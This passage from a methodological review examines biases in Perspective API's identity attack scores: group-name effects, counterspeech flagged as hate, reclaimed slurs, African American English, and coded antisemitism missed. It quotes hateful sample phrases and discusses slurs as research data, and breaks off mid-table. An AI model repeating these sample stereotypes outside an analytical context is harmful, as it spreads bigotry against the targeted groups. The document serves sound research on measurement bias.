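The wording of a group's name also affects the score. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports toxicity scores of 0.08 for "I am a person", 0.39 for "I am a blind person" and 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness". "I am a tall person" scored only 0.03, so describing oneself doesn't raise the score in general. Adding "with mental illnesses" to "I will fight for people" raised the score from 0.14 to 0.54, even though the sentence supports the group.

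Hutchinson and colleagues, all at Google, then ran a larger test on natural sentences. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases about disability. Guidelines from three American organizations recommend some of these phrases, such as "a person with depression", and discourage others, such as "an insane person". On average, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 and the discouraged ones by 0.057.

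Some of the discouraged phrases are slurs, so a higher score for them is partly correct. The recommended phrases are a better test of bias, and their average effect was tiny. Even recommended terms about mental health had an average effect of only 0.02, while the scores for "I am a person with mental illness" and "I am a person" differed by 0.54. Longer sentences contain other words that influence the score, which probably explains much of this gap. Very short test sentences can show that a bias exists, but they can greatly exaggerate its size in ordinary posts.

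Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for the cause in Jigsaw's public data. Of 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic. When they compared equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without such mentions, words about homelessness, guns and drugs were more common in the comments about mental illness. A model could therefore learn to associate a disability with the grim subjects people discuss alongside it, even when they aren't abusing anyone.

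### The same sentence about seven groups

Jin and colleagues measured how identity attack scores change when one group's name replaces another. They used the HateCheck templates that had a sentence for each of the dataset's seven groups, and left out those with slurs specific to one group. This gave 333 templates and 2,331 sentences. The seven sentences from each template form a minimal set, meaning they differ only in the group they name.

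For each sentence, they subtracted the median score of its template:

normalized score = identity attack score − median of the template's seven scores

If "I hate Muslims" scored 0.90 and the median for "I hate [group]" was 0.80, the normalized score would be +0.10. The bias for each group is the average of its normalized scores over all 333 templates. Relative to the other groups, scores were too high for gay people, black people and Muslims, and too low for women and disabled people. The corrected results below imply a slight upward bias for trans people and a downward bias for immigrants.

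The researchers then tested a simple correction on the more varied messages of GPT-HateCheck. They subtracted each group's bias from the scores of messages about that group and applied the usual threshold of 0.5. For a group with a bias of +0.13, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.52. Subtracting the bias has the same effect as raising the threshold for that group to 0.63.

| Group | Direction of bias | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
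|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Down | 62% | 78% | 98% | 95% |
| Trans people | Up | 85% | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Gay people | Up | 95% | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| Black people | Up | 97% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| Disabled people | Down | 55% | 75% | 98% | 96% |
| Muslims | Up | 95% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Immigrants | Down | 58% | 69% | 99% | 97% |

If one forum contained 100 such hateful messages about black people and another contained 100 about disabled people, a researcher using the uncorrected scores would count 97 in the first and 55 in the second. Identity-term bias can therefore lead researchers to underestimate hate against one group as well as overestimate hostility towards another.

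The correction narrowed the range of recall across groups from 42 points to 25 and raised the average F1 from 0.84 to 0.88. F1 rose for women, disabled people and immigrants, and slightly for Muslims. But for black people it fell from 0.90 to 0.87, because recall dropped 13 points while precision rose 5. The remaining differences may also come from the messages, since GPT-3.5 wrote different ones for each group, and some stereotypes are harder to recognize as hate than others.

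These results are the best direct evidence on identity attack scores, but the method can't detect a bias that all seven groups share. If every group name raised the score by 0.2, the median would also rise by 0.2 and the normalized scores would stay the same. This also explains how the score can be too low for disabled people in these results even though Hutchinson and colleagues found that disability terms tend to raise scores. They measured toxicity and compared the terms with pronouns instead of other groups' names.

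An accurate model might not give the seven sentences equal scores, since the score is meant to predict what readers perceive. If readers are quicker to recognize hostility towards black people than towards disabled people, accurate scores will differ too. But for a researcher comparing how much hate two groups receive, the difference is a bias whether it comes from the readers or the model.

In all the other detectors they tested, Jin and colleagues found the same upward bias for gay people, black people and Muslims, and the same downward bias for women and disabled people. Switching to another detector therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The largest bias, about +0.34 for black people, was in ToxDect-roberta, an academic model whose developers had tried to reduce such bias.

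### A gap without any hate

Group names can create a large difference between two sets of posts even if nobody in either set writes anything hateful. Suppose harmless posts have an identity attack score of 0.30 when they name a group and 0.05 when they don't. In set A, perhaps from a forum about religion and politics, 80% of posts name a group. In set B, from a forum about cooking, 20% do. The means are:

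- Set A: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25
- Set B: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

Set A's average is two and a half times set B's, though both contain no hate at all. In general, if shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the posts name a group, and naming one raises the score by *d*, the difference between the means is:

difference = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *d*

The bias here is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. More data won't remove it, and the AUC is 0.80, which many researchers would call a large effect.

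Hateful posts that score 0.80 would have to replace more than 21% of the posts in set B, chosen at random, before set B's average score exceeded set A's.

A threshold of 0.5 would remove the gap in this example, because no post scores that high. Real scores vary more. If 10% of harmless posts that name a group and 1% of other harmless posts exceed the threshold, a researcher would flag 8.2% of set A and 2.8% of set B, a nearly threefold difference.

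The gap disappears if the researcher compares posts that name a group separately from posts that don't. In both sets, the posts that name a group average 0.30 and the others average 0.05. With real posts, the researcher also needs to compare the posts about each group separately. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that if set A mostly mentions Muslims and set B mostly mentions disabled people, set A will score higher even when the sentences are otherwise identical.

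## Counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and dialect

One person may write a slur to insult a stranger, another may repeat it to report the insult, and a third may use it to greet a friend. A moderator who knows who is speaking, to whom, and in reply to what can often tell these posts apart, but Perspective API receives only the text.

### Why the words alone are not enough

Hartmann and colleagues note that a text on its own leaves out the conversation around it, the norms of the community, who is speaking, who the target is, and how the two are related. Perspective scores only the text, so the same text gets the same score wherever someone posts it.

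This limits even a perfect model. The best possible score for a text is an average over the situations in which people write it:

best score = Σ (share of uses in a situation × chance that such a use is an attack)

Suppose people post a certain sentence 1,000 times, 800 times to insult strangers and 200 times among friends who take no offence. The best score from the text alone is 0.8, the share of posts that are insults, and all 1,000 posts get it. In a forum where only the friends post, every one of those scores is a false alarm. More training data won't help, because the text doesn't show whether the sentence is meant as an insult.

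These errors don't cancel out over many posts, either. They fall mostly on communities that use a phrase differently from most other people.

Many posts do contain clues, of course. "He called me" before a slur suggests a report, not an insult.

### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hate speech. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds text classifiers.) Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses a hateful phrase. Someone who replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes mentions the phrase, and often has to repeat it word for word.

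The researchers took hateful statements and replies to them from two existing collections, keeping only replies by human experts. Judging from the published percentages, there were 90 replies and about as many hateful statements. A good detector would flag all the statements and none of the replies.

| Detector | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
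| Perspective API, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective API, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa, an open hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Identity attack flagged 19 of the 90 replies and toxicity flagged 18, so choosing the more suitable attribute didn't help here. In Jin and colleagues' tests, identity attack outperformed toxicity most clearly on swearing, personal abuse and reclaimed slurs. With so few replies, the error rate is uncertain, and the reported margin puts it between about 14% and 29%.

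Identity attack flagged most of the counterspeech in HateCheck, doing worse than on the experts' replies, probably because the two are written differently. A typical HateCheck example puts "[group] are scum" in quotation marks and adds that such statements are deeply hurtful, so the hateful phrase makes up much of the text. The experts' replies tend to surround the phrase with calm argument. Ordinary users are less patient than experts, so their counterspeech may well score higher than these replies.

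Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish mentions from uses, which Perspective API can't be asked to do. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of replies as harmful when it misclassified a mention as a use, compared with 4.5% when it classified the mention correctly. These figures combine replies to hate with replies to misinformation. They support the idea that confusing use with mention causes the false alarms, though some replies may be harder to classify in every respect.

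Quotation marks didn't help GPT-4, although they should make a mention obvious. Among replies to hate, it flagged two of the seven with quotation marks and six of the 83 without. Seven replies are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the researchers plausibly suggest that people put the harshest language in quotation marks to distance themselves from it.

The error rate also depended on which group the reply defended. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies about Jewish people and 1% of those about women.

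Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples, and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4 then flagged fewer than 2% of the replies to hate, while its detection of hateful statements fell only from 80% to 78%. Users cannot give Perspective API such an explanation.

### People who describe racism, and people who are angry about it

People also repeat hateful words to describe what has happened to them. A study of a neighbourhood-based social media platform found that five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism as toxic, a broader category than identity attack. Users also disproportionately flagged these posts. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it. Reframing the platform's guidelines made people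 of different political views less likely to flag such posts.

The finding about human users matters for measurement as well as moderation. If raters label a woman's account of racist abuse in a supermarket as an identity attack, a model trained on their labels will make the same mistake. A researcher who checks the model against similar raters will see that its scores match their labels and conclude that it works.

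Rho and others at Virginia Tech (2024) studied how the language of racist remarks differs from that of people recalling them. They collected examples of racial microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) and Black users' accounts of experiencing them, then checked the labels with Black workshop participants. Both kinds of post are about race, so a detector that relies on topic will tend to confuse them.

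Anger and sadness could be another source of error, since both hateful posts and posts about hate express negative feelings. Jin and colleagues found that the identity attack score wrongly flags harmless GPT-HateCheck messages more often when their main emotion is negative than when it is positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose each message's main emotion from a list of 27. The negative group had 523 harmless messages and the positive group had 811, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

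But emotion may not explain the false alarms either. More than three quarters of the positive messages express admiration, and many are simple compliments to a group. The negative messages probably include most of the counterspeech, some of which quotes hateful statements, so the false alarms could come from the quoted words. GPT-4o was also asked for the emotion "towards" the group, and that question has no obvious answer when a message expresses fury at racists.

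The results for single emotions also suggest that a gloomy tone alone doesn't produce a high score. The identity attack score classified 91% of the 55 sad messages correctly, compared with 71% of the 1,067 disapproving ones and 55% of the 47 annoyed ones. These figures cover both hateful and harmless messages, so the errors include missed hate as well as false alarms.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur among themselves to show friendship or pride. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), an early study of tweets by drag queens, drew attention to how automated moderation affects such language. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that Perspective API over-moderates reclaimed slurs.

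*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compares identity attack scores with the judgments of people the slurs target. The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter, and added examples from existing datasets. They chose 100 texts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people in AI research. Six people finished annotating the n-word texts, six the f-word texts and nine the b-word texts.

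The annotators saw only the text, as Perspective API does. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, once on the assumption that the author belonged to the group and once on the assumption that the author didn't. The researchers then calculated the average distance between these answers and the scores:

gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the text − identity attack score|

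If three of six annotators would report a text that scores 0.8, its gap is 0.3.

| Slur | Gap if the author is in the group | Gap if the author is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Identity attack scores for texts containing the n-word are much closer to what annotators would want if the author were an outsider than if the author were Black. No text with the word scored below 0.40, although annotators reported fewer texts when they imagined a Black author. One post used the word to mean roughly "this guy" while expressing amazement that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN", and it scored at least 0.73.

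The n-word figures also show how much the assumed author affects annotators' answers. Perspective API's scores were an average of 0.42 away from the answers under one assumption and 0.14 away under the other, so the two sets of answers must differ by at least 0.28 on average. Any model that gives each text a single score must therefore miss by an average of at least 0.14 across the two assumptions. Perspective API missed by 0.28, so at least half of its error was unavoidable.

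For the f-slur, the author's assumed identity made little difference to the gap, and the scores were poor either way. A post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word as British slang for a cigarette, scored at least 0.70. A post that told someone to shut up and called them a compound of the same word scored at most 0.10, though nearly all the annotators would have reported it if an outsider had written it. A post that strung several slurs together to mock people who talk like Nazis scored 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would report it. Repeated or combined slurs were a common cause of large gaps.

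The b-word was the exception, as its scores best matched the annotators' answers when the annotators imagined a woman as the author. The researchers note that the word is now common in mainstream American culture, even in restaurant names. This may be why identity attack scores were low for reclaimed slurs in GPT-HateCheck, where one example uses the b-word to send love to women. A good result for one slur is weak evidence that other slurs are scored well.

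Several features of the study's design limit how reliable the gaps are. The researchers picked texts that Detoxify, an open-source detector, had rated either very high or very low for identity attack, so ordinary uses in between are missing. They also treated Perspective API's scores as calibrated probabilities, so part of each gap may come from the scale of the scores rather than from errors in assessing the texts. With six annotators, one person changing their answer moves the share by 0.17, more than the entire out-group gap for the n-word.

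The annotators also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, never exceeded 0.33. A common standard for high agreement is 0.80.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is outside the group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

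Agreement is lowest where the score seemed to do best. This may be because annotators wanted to report most n-word texts by outsiders, which leaves little variation for alpha to measure. If so, the gap is small because both numbers are high for most texts, and it doesn't show that the score identifies the hateful ones.

Annotators disagree partly because they lack context. One read a post joking that women "want a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. But the researchers argue that much of the disagreement is real, because members of a community don't all view its slurs the same way. In an interview, one trans annotator described the f-word as belonging to gay men, and so as an outsider's word for trans people.

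All this makes it hard to say what the correct score would be. An average of six opinions from people in AI research doesn't establish what Black or LGBTQ people in general think. The study gives stronger evidence that the correct score depends on who the author is, which Perspective doesn't consider. Guessing each author's identity might improve the scores, but the researchers oppose this because it would support surveillance.

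### African American English

Dialect can raise scores even when a post contains no slur and mentions no group. African American English is a set of varieties of American English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes two friendly posts that a filter built on Perspective API rated "very rude". In one, the writer used "queen" to celebrate a woman. In the other, the writer told a friend who was doing well financially "betta do it sis".

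*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) measured the problem on a large scale. The researchers built two classifiers and tested them on two collections, more than 100,000 tweets in all, that people had already labelled. According to the Allen School (2019), the computer science school at the University of Washington, the share of inoffensive tweets wrongly flagged as offensive was:

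| Collection | African American English | General American English |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 46% | 9% |
| The other dataset | 26% | 5% |

In both collections, a harmless tweet in African American English was about five times as likely to be flagged. These results come from the researchers' own classifiers, not from Perspective API, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased*. The researchers later tested Perspective API and found similar bias.

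They also ran their classifiers on larger collections. In one collection of 5.4 million tweets, posts by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. This difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the groups' tweets could differ in content. The labelled tweets are better evidence, since people had judged them inoffensive.

A model can learn this bias from its raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied who finds which posts offensive or racist, and why. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters.

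In the study of 15 posts, raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (correlation −0.57). Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of posts in African American English didn't differ significantly.

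In the larger study, conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The effect on racism ratings was about twice as strong for posts containing the form of the n-word that ends in "a", which Black speakers often use without hostility. Balancing a pool of raters by race, as Goyal and colleagues did, therefore doesn't ensure a balance of beliefs.

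Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective API's toxicity scores resemble. On the 113 anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with everyone else's. On the 270 posts in African American English, the scores correlated slightly more with white raters' ratings than with Black raters' (a difference of 0.08). Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.056 and *p* = 0.07). There is stronger evidence that, on the dialect posts, the scores correlate more with the ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English than with those of people who don't (a difference of 0.14, *p* = 0.003).

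This doesn't show that Jigsaw's raters held racist beliefs. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings. The result for anti-Black posts also has a simpler explanation. People with racist beliefs may object only to the crudest of these posts, and scores from a model that relies on crude words would tend to match their ratings. The test also compared toxicity scores with ratings of racism, which aren't the same thing, and Sap and colleagues call it a pilot study.

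None of these results gives an error rate for identity attack scores on African American English. The bias could be smaller than for toxicity scores, since ordinary swearing raises identity attack scores less. But it is unlikely to be zero, because some speakers use the n-word casually, and that word tends to raise the score.

### How a community that opposes hate can score higher

One hypothetical forum supports people who face racism, and 30% of its posts are counterspeech and none are hateful. Another covers local news, and 2% of its posts are hateful and nobody answers them. Gligorić and colleagues measured the identity attack flagging rates below for counterspeech and hate. The other two rates are assumptions.

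| Kind of post | Support forum | News forum | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech | 30% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Hateful | 0% | 2% | 66.7% |
| Harmless, names a group | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 70% | 90% | 1% |
| **All posts flagged** | **7.0%** | **3.0%** | |

The support forum has more than twice the share of flagged posts, though only the news forum contains hate. For the two forums to have equal shares of flagged posts, about 8% of the news forum's posts would have to be hateful. Average scores can mislead in the same way, because counterspeech that scores higher than ordinary posts raises the mean even if it stays below the threshold.

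A single forum can also appear to get worse when its members start to resist hate. If moderators delete a racist post but leave 20 replies that quote and condemn it, the remaining posts contain no hate but may still have a higher average score than before the incident.

Comparing only posts that name a group reduces identity-term bias but doesn't solve this problem. If all the counterspeech and all the hateful posts in the example name a group, Perspective API flags 21.1% of the posts that name a group in the support forum and 21.3% in the news forum. The two forums look equally hostile, although a fifth of these posts in the news forum are hateful and none in the support forum are.

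## Coded hate and differences between topics

Counterspeech can score high although it is harmless. Coded hate causes the opposite error, because the writer leaves the hostile part unsaid.

### Why hateful posts can score low

A post might claim that a small circle of bankers planned the COVID-19 pandemic to enrich themselves. It contains no slur or threat and names no identity group. Readers who know the old conspiracy theories about Jews and money may recognize it as antisemitic, while others see an odd complaint about banks. Perspective API scores only the text, which doesn't explicitly attack anyone's identity. Training a model to treat every such post as hateful wouldn't help much, since most criticism of bankers has nothing to do with Jews.

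Raters miss coded hate too. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) cites a comment from Jigsaw's published data that mentions "occultist blood suckers" and accuses Zionists of wanting a world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers gave it an average toxicity of 0.33, so even a model trained perfectly on their ratings would score it low.

In some discussions, most of the hate is coded. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Decoding Antisemitism Report* describes an analysis of 3,780 comments on the websites and social media pages of leading German media, including reactions to criminal proceedings against three former concentration camp employees. A quarter of the comments contained antisemitic statements, and almost all of these were hidden. The share is surely lower under ordinary news, but a study that counted only open hostility in such a debate would miss nearly all of the antisemitic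 comments.

Coded language also lowers scores when the rest of the text is openly hateful. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) reports that the same hateful sentences got lower average identity attack and toxicity scores when they used a coded term for a group instead of its usual name.

### Antisemitism on Telegram and Twitter

Mihaljević and Steffen tested Perspective API on 3,642 German posts from the pandemic. About 3,200 came from Telegram channels that spread conspiracy theories or criticized the restrictions. The researchers used keywords related to antisemitism to find the other 400 or so, which were tweets about Querdenken, a German protest movement against the restrictions. A team of nine labelled the posts, usually one person per post. They agreed strongly (Cohen's kappa of 0.84) on a further 445 posts used to check consistency.

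The team labelled 679 posts, about 19%, as expressing or discussing antisemitism, and sorted them into three forms. Explicit antisemitism is open hostility to Jews. Encoded antisemitism blames real or imagined elites, using antisemitic stereotypes without mentioning Jews or Israel. Post-Holocaust antisemitism uses Holocaust victims for a political purpose, for instance by equating vaccination rules with Nazi persecution.

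| Posts | Median identity attack score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to antisemitism | 0.33 |
| Expressing or discussing antisemitism | 0.70 |
| – explicit | 0.83 |
| – post-Holocaust | 0.63 |
| – encoded | 0.53 |

Identity attack scores detect explicit antisemitism well. Of 89 posts that openly endorsed antisemitism, 85 scored above 0.5 for identity attack and 69 scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Posts with coded antisemitism scored much lower, though still higher than unrelated posts.

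The 0.70 figure includes posts that condemn antisemitism, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.33 is not clear evidence that the score detects antisemitism. Of the 679 posts, about 68% affirmed antisemitism, 24% criticized it, and the rest were neutral or unclear. The critical posts had the highest medians on four of the five attributes tested, ranging from 0.45 to 0.74, while affirmative posts scored about the same as neutral ones. For example, a sentence about the Holocaust's unique contempt for humanity had an identity attack score of 0.93, while a denial that the Holocaust happened scored 0.07.

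A researcher who compared the two groups' typical scores would have concluded that the critics of antisemitism were more hateful than the antisemites. Comparing the two platforms by score would also have been misleading. The published percentages imply that about 13% of the Telegram posts and 9% of the tweets affirmed antisemitism, but the tweets had the higher median score for severe toxicity, 0.29 against 0.18.

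It is less clear that criticism itself raised the scores. By the same percentages, about 19 in 20 critical posts were tweets, and more than nine in ten affirmative posts came from Telegram. The tweets contained the researchers' keywords by design, and Telegram posts can be much longer. The reversal may therefore reflect vocabulary and length more than stance. The comparison is still unreliable, because real groups of posts also differ in vocabulary and length.

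An experiment supports the vocabulary explanation. When Mihaljević and Steffen added a hashtag meaning "Jews" to the end of all 679 posts, the average identity attack score rose by 0.20, and the share above 0.5 rose from 72% to 96%. The hashtag barely affected the scores of posts over 2,000 characters, which is expected if the service reads only the first 501 characters. Replacing words for Jews with common codes in the 89 explicit posts usually lowered the score, but at least 73 of the 89 stayed above 0.5 with every code tested, presumably because the rest of the text was openly hostile.

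### A larger test of antisemitic comments

In a follow-up, *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024) separated the effect of naming the group from the effect of antisemitism. They scored about 57,000 English, French and German comments that experts had labelled, roughly 3,500 of them as antisemitic. They then divided the comments by whether they contained a word related to Jews or Israel.

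| Median identity attack score | No such word | Such a word |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 (45,761 comments) | 0.59 (7,769 comments) |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 (969 comments) | 0.64 (2,522 comments) |

Among comments that didn't mention Jews or Israel, the median score was 0.34 higher for antisemitic comments than for harmless ones. Among comments that did, the gap was only about 0.05 (the published table gives 0.07, which doesn't match the medians it lists). A typical harmless comment that mentioned Jews or Israel scored higher than a typical antisemitic comment that didn't. One comment saying only that Jews need their own state scored 0.80.

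Researchers studying antisemitism often collect posts by searching for words such as "Jews" and "Israel", but the score is worst at separating antisemitic from harmless text in those posts. It appears to do better when posts on all topics are compared, though much of the difference in scores comes from how often people mention Jews.

About 70% of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.7, the threshold Jigsaw recommended. The share of missed antisemitism is probably higher, because Steffen and colleagues left out comments that are antisemitic only when read with the article or an earlier reply.

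### Coded hate against other groups

Kumar and colleagues found early evidence that the problem extends to other groups in a survey that used comments collected between December 2019 and August 2020. Of the 100 comments that American raters considered far more toxic than their Perspective API scores indicated, 39% were identity attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Of the 100 comments that raters considered far less toxic than their scores indicated, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't mind.

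The 39% describes only the most extreme disagreements, so it is not the share of identity attacks that the service missed. It also concerns the toxicity score of an older model. Using identity attack scores might have avoided some of these errors.

A much larger audit shows that the problem persisted, mainly for implicit hate. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four English datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. For each service, they used the highest score among the categories that best matched a dataset's labels, so the Perspective API results don't reflect identity attack scores alone.

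| Dataset | Kind of hate | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, longer comments | 20.9% | 3.3% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short posts | 20.6% | 42.3% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Implicit, real posts | 55.0% | 21.8% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 75.4% | 1.2% | 0.83 |

Perspective API missed about a fifth of the explicit hate and more than half of the implicit hate. On ToxiGen, implicit hate usually scored above harmless text (AUC 0.83), even if it rarely reached the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of it. On SBIC, the scores separated hateful from harmless posts less well, so a lower threshold would also have flagged many more harmless posts.

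Two of the researchers reread a sample of Perspective API's errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Of the texts labeled hateful that the API had missed, they judged that 11% weren't hateful and were unsure about another 12%. Ordinary positive words often lowered the scores of the texts that were hateful.

The audit also measured how well the services ranked texts about each target group, using a version of AUC in which half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. Perspective API's results were:

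| Target group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Asian people | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Disabled people | 0.95 | – | 0.82 |
| Jewish people | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Black people | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Latino people | 0.98 | – | 0.72 |

Texts about Latino people had the best result on Civil Comments and the worst on ToxiGen. The Civil Comments result is based on only 130 comments, but the result for texts about LGBTQIA+ people was also lower on ToxiGen (0.73) than on HateXplain (0.89). In Jin and colleagues' tests, where most hateful messages were direct, the identity attack score caught 95% of the hateful messages about gay people. A good result on open hate against one group is therefore weak evidence that the score will catch coded hate against the same group.

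In their summary, the researchers say that, across all five services, coded abuse is missed most often when it targets LGBTQIA+ people. When they discuss missed hate in general, they instead name disabled, Asian and Latino people, and suggest that training data contain too few examples of hate against these groups.

Hostile posts can also rely on fear rather than abuse. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) examined posts in Indian WhatsApp groups that present Muslims as a threat. On average, these posts had a lower toxicity score than hate speech about Muslims, closer to that of posts without such fear. The hate speech came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference, and the study did not test identity attack scores. Still, a researcher who ranked these groups by toxicity could easily overlook those where members spread fear of Muslims.

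### Validating on the topic and target group

In its documentation, Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on comments held back from training. The audit found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figures are probably correct for text like its own, but they are poor evidence of how accurate the scores would be in a study of conspiracy theories on Telegram.

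Hate against different groups uses different language, which helps explain why a classifier that is accurate for one group can be less accurate for another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups performed poorly on hate against others. The words that distinguished hate against each group often came from stereotypes, histories of oppression and current social movements specific to that group. The language varied more with the type of identity targeted, such as race or gender, than with the group's social power.

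A single recall figure hides these differences because it is an average over kinds of hate. If a share *e* of the hateful posts is explicit:

overall recall = *e* × recall for explicit hate + (1 − *e*) × recall for coded hate

In the audit's results for Civil Comments and SBIC, recall was 79% for explicit hate and 45% for coded hate. At those rates, a researcher would detect about 756 of 1,000 hateful posts in a forum where 90% of them are explicit, but only 484 of 1,000 in a forum where 10% are explicit. The second forum would seem to contain about a third less hate, only because more of its hate is coded.

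Newer classifiers need the same scrutiny. Steffen and colleagues trained a small language model to detect antisemitism, and its F1 for antisemitic comments was 0.70 on discussions like those in its training data. It fell to 0.60 on two news events that weren't in the training data and to 0.53 on a separate collection of tweets. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the same comments scored higher on all three and declined less, with F1 scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.70.

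Prompting a language model instead of training it hasn't solved the problem either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 labelled tweets, giving them a definition of antisemitism. The best F1 was 0.66, and the models mistook quotations, news reports and critical posts for antisemitism. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting found only 42% to 59% of implicit hate, while a system with a community consultation step found 75%. Today's models may well do better, but researchers can only find out by testing them on their own topic.

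Researchers should therefore validate the score on posts about the topic and target group they are studying, separately for each set of posts they compare. Using a threshold from another study does not replace this validation. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that the published guidance on thresholds was validated only for particular collections and tasks.

Labellers need to know the topic's coded language and history, and they should record whether a post endorses a hateful idea or criticizes it. Otherwise, the labels may contain the same errors as the scores.

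This takes a lot of labelling. With 100 hateful posts, a recall of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10

Finding 100 hateful posts in each set means labelling about 2,000 random posts per set if 5% are hateful, or about 34,000 at the 0.29% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring posts saves work, but researchers who skip the low-scoring ones can't tell how much coded hate they have missed.

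## Reliability across languages and countries

Validating the identity attack score on English posts doesn't show how it behaves on French or Turkish ones. In another language, the score may fail to rank hateful posts above harmless ones. Or it may rank them well but run higher or lower overall, so that a 0.6 in French isn't equivalent to a 0.6 in English.

Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose hateful English posts score 0.65 and harmless ones 0.25, and the model scores equivalent German posts 0.3 higher, at 0.95 and 0.55. The ranking is perfect within each language, with an AUC and an average precision of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags only the hateful posts in English and every post in German. Any change that keeps a language's posts in the same order leaves its AUC and average precision unchanged, even if the mean score or the share of posts flagged changes a lot.

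### Ranking hateful tweets in eight languages

The annotated day of Twitter from Tonneau and colleagues gives the best evidence on ranking. The average precision of about 0.15 across their eight languages conceals large differences. Each language has a random sample of 30,000 tweets:

| Language | Hateful tweets | Base rate | Average precision, identity attack | Average precision ÷ base rate (rounded) |
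|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 85 |
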